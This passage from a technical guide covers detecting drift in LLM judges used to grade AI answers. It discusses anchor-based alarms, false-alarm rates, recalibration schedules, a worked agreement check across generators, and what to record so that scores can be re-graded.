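The result of 60 out of 60 is better evidence for detection than for the rule. The new version was more lenient, and the quality alarm responds only to falling scores, so the rule had little chance of blaming the system by mistake. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the system's scores. On the first dataset, the rule was right in 91 of the 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 answers, and in 110 with a waiting period of 300.

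In half of those 120 runs, the answers had also become worse, but Li counts "the judge changed" as the correct conclusion for them too. A team that gets this result therefore still has to check whether the answers have become worse, once it has a judge it can trust.

The number of anchors made a large difference. With 50 anchors and a re-score after every twentieth answer, a similar monitor detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li artificially lowered the stronger judge's scores, the sparse anchors showed the drop so slowly that the rule attributed it to the system rather than the judge in 48 of 60 runs.

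Li compared the monitor with a common alternative, a z-test on recent anchor scores that is repeated after each new score. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the assistant-answer streams in which nothing changed. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% risk of a false alarm, but here the test ran up to 240 times, and each run could raise one.

#### Cost and limits

The monitor cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every answer. The cheap judge accounted for about 13 percentage points of this, the stronger judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. A version that cost 21% as much as full scoring by the stronger judge missed most of the real drops in quality. These relative costs matter less to a large service, which can run the monitor on a random subset of its traffic.

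Human labels on the anchors can go out of date. If a team updates the stronger judge's instructions to follow a new standard but keeps the old labels, the monitor may raise an alarm even when the judge correctly applies that standard. The anchor totals also combine all topics, so a change limited to one topic, such as programming, takes longer to detect. Gradual changes may also take longer to detect than the abrupt ones that were simulated.

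For a team with a distilled judge, the main gap is that neither alarm tests whether that judge is still accurate. Both judges score the sampled answers, so the team already has the data for such a test. It could keep another running total, betting that the judges' agreement has fallen below its usual level, such as 85%. If agreement fell to 79%, the total would need at least about 230 sampled answers, on average, to reach an alarm threshold of 20, which allows a 5% risk of a false alarm.

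### When to run a check

Some events call for a check straight away, before anyone relies on new scores:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new generator family | Fresh answers from that family, with human labels |
| A new type of task or user | Fresh items of that type, with human labels |
| A new grading rule | Anchors and fresh answers, with new labels under the new rule |
| A new version of the teacher or stronger judge | Both versions on the same stored answers |
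| New serving software or a new provider | The cheap judge on its anchors |
| A generator trained against the judge | Answers read by people, and scores from an unrelated judge |

A rule change needn't cause a long delay if the human-labelled set is small. At LinkedIn, Le and colleagues keep a set of a few hundred examples and can update it within hours of a policy change.

Scheduled checks are meant to catch changes that nobody announced, such as users gradually asking harder questions. There is little evidence on how often to run them, so the interval is a matter of judgment. Netflix checked weekly, but its trial lasted five weeks and raised no alarm, so it can't show whether monthly checks would have been enough. LinkedIn samples its traffic daily, but mainly to test its search engine with the judge's grades, not to test the judge. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*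 (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends periodic human review but doesn't give an interval.

A team can estimate how many extra mistakes a judge will make before a scheduled check detects a fall in its accuracy. If a judge grades ten million answers a day and its accuracy falls by six percentage points, it makes 600,000 extra mistakes a day. If the fall is equally likely on any day, it goes unnoticed for an average of three and a half days with weekly checks and 15 days with monthly ones, which amounts to 2.1 million or 9 million extra mistakes. For a judge that grades 5,000 answers a month, the same fall causes about 300 extra mistakes a month, so a quarterly check may be enough.

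Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of monthly checks has a 46% chance of at least one. Lowering the chance to 1% per check reduces the yearly figure to 11%, but each check then needs more items to detect the same fall.

The team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends. Le and colleagues require a kappa of at least 0.7 between the distilled judge and experts. Goldfarb and colleagues aim for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 between experts and an F1 score above 0.70 for the judge. These thresholds are conventions and don't account for how much harm a wrong verdict does. A limit on how far the judge's score may fall below its last accepted back-test result is often more useful, especially if it applies to each generator separately.

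### When recalibration pays

The *PromptOps* experiments with shopping-chatbot conversations also compared recalibrating the judge on a fixed schedule with recalibrating it in response to errors. Kleinkop and colleagues used streams of 500 turns. On the fixed schedule, they revised the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In the alternative, they revised it whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a limit.

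Kleinkop and colleagues ran this comparison with two ways of revising the prompt. In GEPA, a language model studies the judge's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. In Rubric Synthesis, a model writes twelve grading guides and keeps the best, or the existing one if none is better. The abrupt change in the mix of scores came after turn 214. The table gives the median error on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trigger for a revision | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis |
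|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over the last 20 turns | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error of 0.6 over the last 20 turns | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over the last 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Error of 0.6 over the last 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Seven of the eight error-based settings did at least as well as the fixed schedule. The most sensitive setting did best, but it probably triggered a revision almost every time it had 20 new scores, because the judges' usual error was about 0.5, already above the limit of 0.4. That could mean more than 20 revisions, compared with six on the fixed schedule, so the result supports frequent revision as much as it supports responding to errors.

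Revision helped the judges recover after the change, but usually not completely. In a wider test, all twelve combinations of judge and method lost some of their lead over the original prompt immediately after the change. All twelve were ahead again by the end, but most by less than before. More expensive methods didn't reliably do better.

The experiments favour quick responses more than real conditions would, because the human scores arrived immediately and for every turn. A team that gets 100 labels a week can't respond within 20 items. Revising a prompt also takes much less work than retraining a judge. For a fine-tuned judge, it makes more sense to investigate when errors appear, and to retrain only when the cause is clear and there are enough new examples.

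### A worked check

Suppose a team has its cheap judge and a stronger judge grade 500 fresh answers each month. In May they agree on 425, or 85%. In June they agree on 395, or 79%. The size of the fall relative to chance variation is

$$z = \frac{0.85 - 0.79}{\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 2.5$$

where 0.82 is the agreement over both months. A difference this large would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time.

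The stronger judge's scores on its anchors are steady, so a change in that judge is an unlikely explanation. The cheap judge also gives the same verdicts on its own anchors as before. The team then separates the June answers by generator:

| Answers | Agreement | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All, May | 425 of 500 (85.0%) | ±3.1 points |
| All, June | 395 of 500 (79.0%) | ±3.6 points |
| Older generators, June | 280 of 333 (84.1%) | ±3.9 points |
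| New generator, June | 115 of 167 (68.9%) | ±7.0 points |

Agreement on the older generators has hardly changed since May. Agreement is 15 points lower on the new generator than on the older ones (z ≈ 3.9), and this gap accounts for nearly all of the overall fall. The likely cause is input drift from the new generator.

To find out which judge is wrong about the new generator's answers, people label the 52 answers on which the judges disagree, without seeing either verdict. If they side with the stronger judge on 40 and the cheap judge on 12, the cheap judge is the main problem. People should also label some of the 115 answers on which the judges agree, in case both judges are wrong about them.

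If 34 of the cheap judge's 40 errors were wrong passes and the other six were wrong fails, the new generator got 28 more passes than it should have. That raises its pass rate by about 17 points, enough to move it several places up a ranking.

The team should keep the judge for the older generators and stop using its uncorrected scores for the new one. It should then collect the stronger judge's verdicts on many more of the new generator's answers and retrain. Sending all of the new generator's answers to the stronger judge in the meantime would be expensive. At LinkedIn's ratio of costs, sending it a third of the traffic would multiply the grading bill by about 31. If the team needs only an average score, it can send a random sample instead.

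Recalibrating all the scores together would be a mistake. The 28 extra passes are 5.6% of the 500 answers. If the judge's pass rates for the older generators were accurate, subtracting 5.6 points from every generator's rate would make those rates too low and leave the new generator's rate about 11 points too high.

Retraining may not close the whole 15-point gap. In Singh and colleagues' tests, training on newer answers added about four points on average, and some of the gap may exist because the new generator's answers are harder to grade. If the retrained judge still grades them inaccurately, the team will have to keep using the stronger judge for that generator.

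If people had instead sided with each judge on 26 of the 52 answers, the stronger judge would be no better than the cheap one on those answers, and training on its verdicts would probably not help. The team would then need human labels or a different stronger judge.

### Choosing an action

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Agreement with people is within the limit for every generator and task, and anchors are steady | Keep the judge |
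| Only the stronger judge's anchor scores have moved | Keep the cheap judge and set a new baseline for comparing the two |
| Scores are too high or too low by a similar amount for every generator | Recalibrate, using a fresh human-labelled sample |
| The judge is wrong mainly on new answers, tasks or rules, and reliable new labels are available | Retrain, and use the stronger judge or people for those items until the new judge passes |
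| The cheap judge's own anchor verdicts have changed unexpectedly | Withdraw it until the team has restored the old set-up |
| The judge can barely tell good answers from bad, or still ranks generators wrongly after retraining | Withdraw it for that task |
| Both judges often disagree with people | Withdraw both as a standard, and check the grading rules and human labels before training anything |

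A team may need to take different actions for different parts of its traffic, as in the worked check. It can withdraw a judge from one task and keep using it for others.

A retrained judge needs a back-test on fresh answers from both old and new generators before it replaces the old judge. At Netflix, a person must approve any new grading guide, and the team keeps the previous version so it can switch back. The same precautions suit a fine-tuned judge, and keeping its old weights takes little space.

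Answers that revealed a problem are useful training examples, but once the judge has been trained on them they can't serve as the test. Netflix adds each week's labelled sample to its tuning and validation data, so a later sample has to provide the independent check. It also helps if the people who label the test data didn't label the training data. The researchers who audited the text-to-SQL judge chose not to fine-tune any judge on their labelled set, because the same people would then have supplied both sets of labels.

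### What to record and when to re-grade

A score is hard to interpret later unless the team knows exactly how the judge produced it. Each score should come with the following information, or a link to it:

| Record | Details |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact weights or dated model version, base model and teacher |
| Instructions | Version of the prompt and of the grading rules |
| Set-up | Provider, serving software, numerical precision and sampling settings |
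| Item | Question, full answer, any reference, and version of the generator |
| Result | Raw output, final verdict, order of the answers, and whether the program could read the verdict |
| Context | Date, any correction or escalation, and the latest back-test |

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool that automatically saves much of this, including the full configuration, software versions and individual verdicts. When a commercial model has no dated version name, the date and the most recent anchor results are the best available evidence of which version was in use.

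Raw outputs are worth keeping even after a program has extracted the verdicts, because they can show whether parsing failures affected the measured accuracy. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had two models debate which answer was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the final decision. Their program had recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, without saving the original text or marking the failure, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate rather than this rule.

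Reports for other people should also state what would trigger a re-evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes versioning and criteria for re-evaluation.

Old results need re-grading before they are compared with results from a different judge or under different rules. NAAIMES advises using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every output in a comparison. Re-grading is cheap with a distilled judge. At LinkedIn's cost ratio, re-grading a million answers costs about as much as grading 11,000 with o3.

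The team also needs to re-grade answers when a check finds that past scores were wrong. In the worked check, this applies to every answer scored from the new generator since its introduction, because the May sample contained none of them. If the date of a change is unknown, the team should re-grade answers back to the last check that the judge passed. It should keep the old scores next to the new ones so that anyone reviewing an earlier decision can see the scores it was based on.
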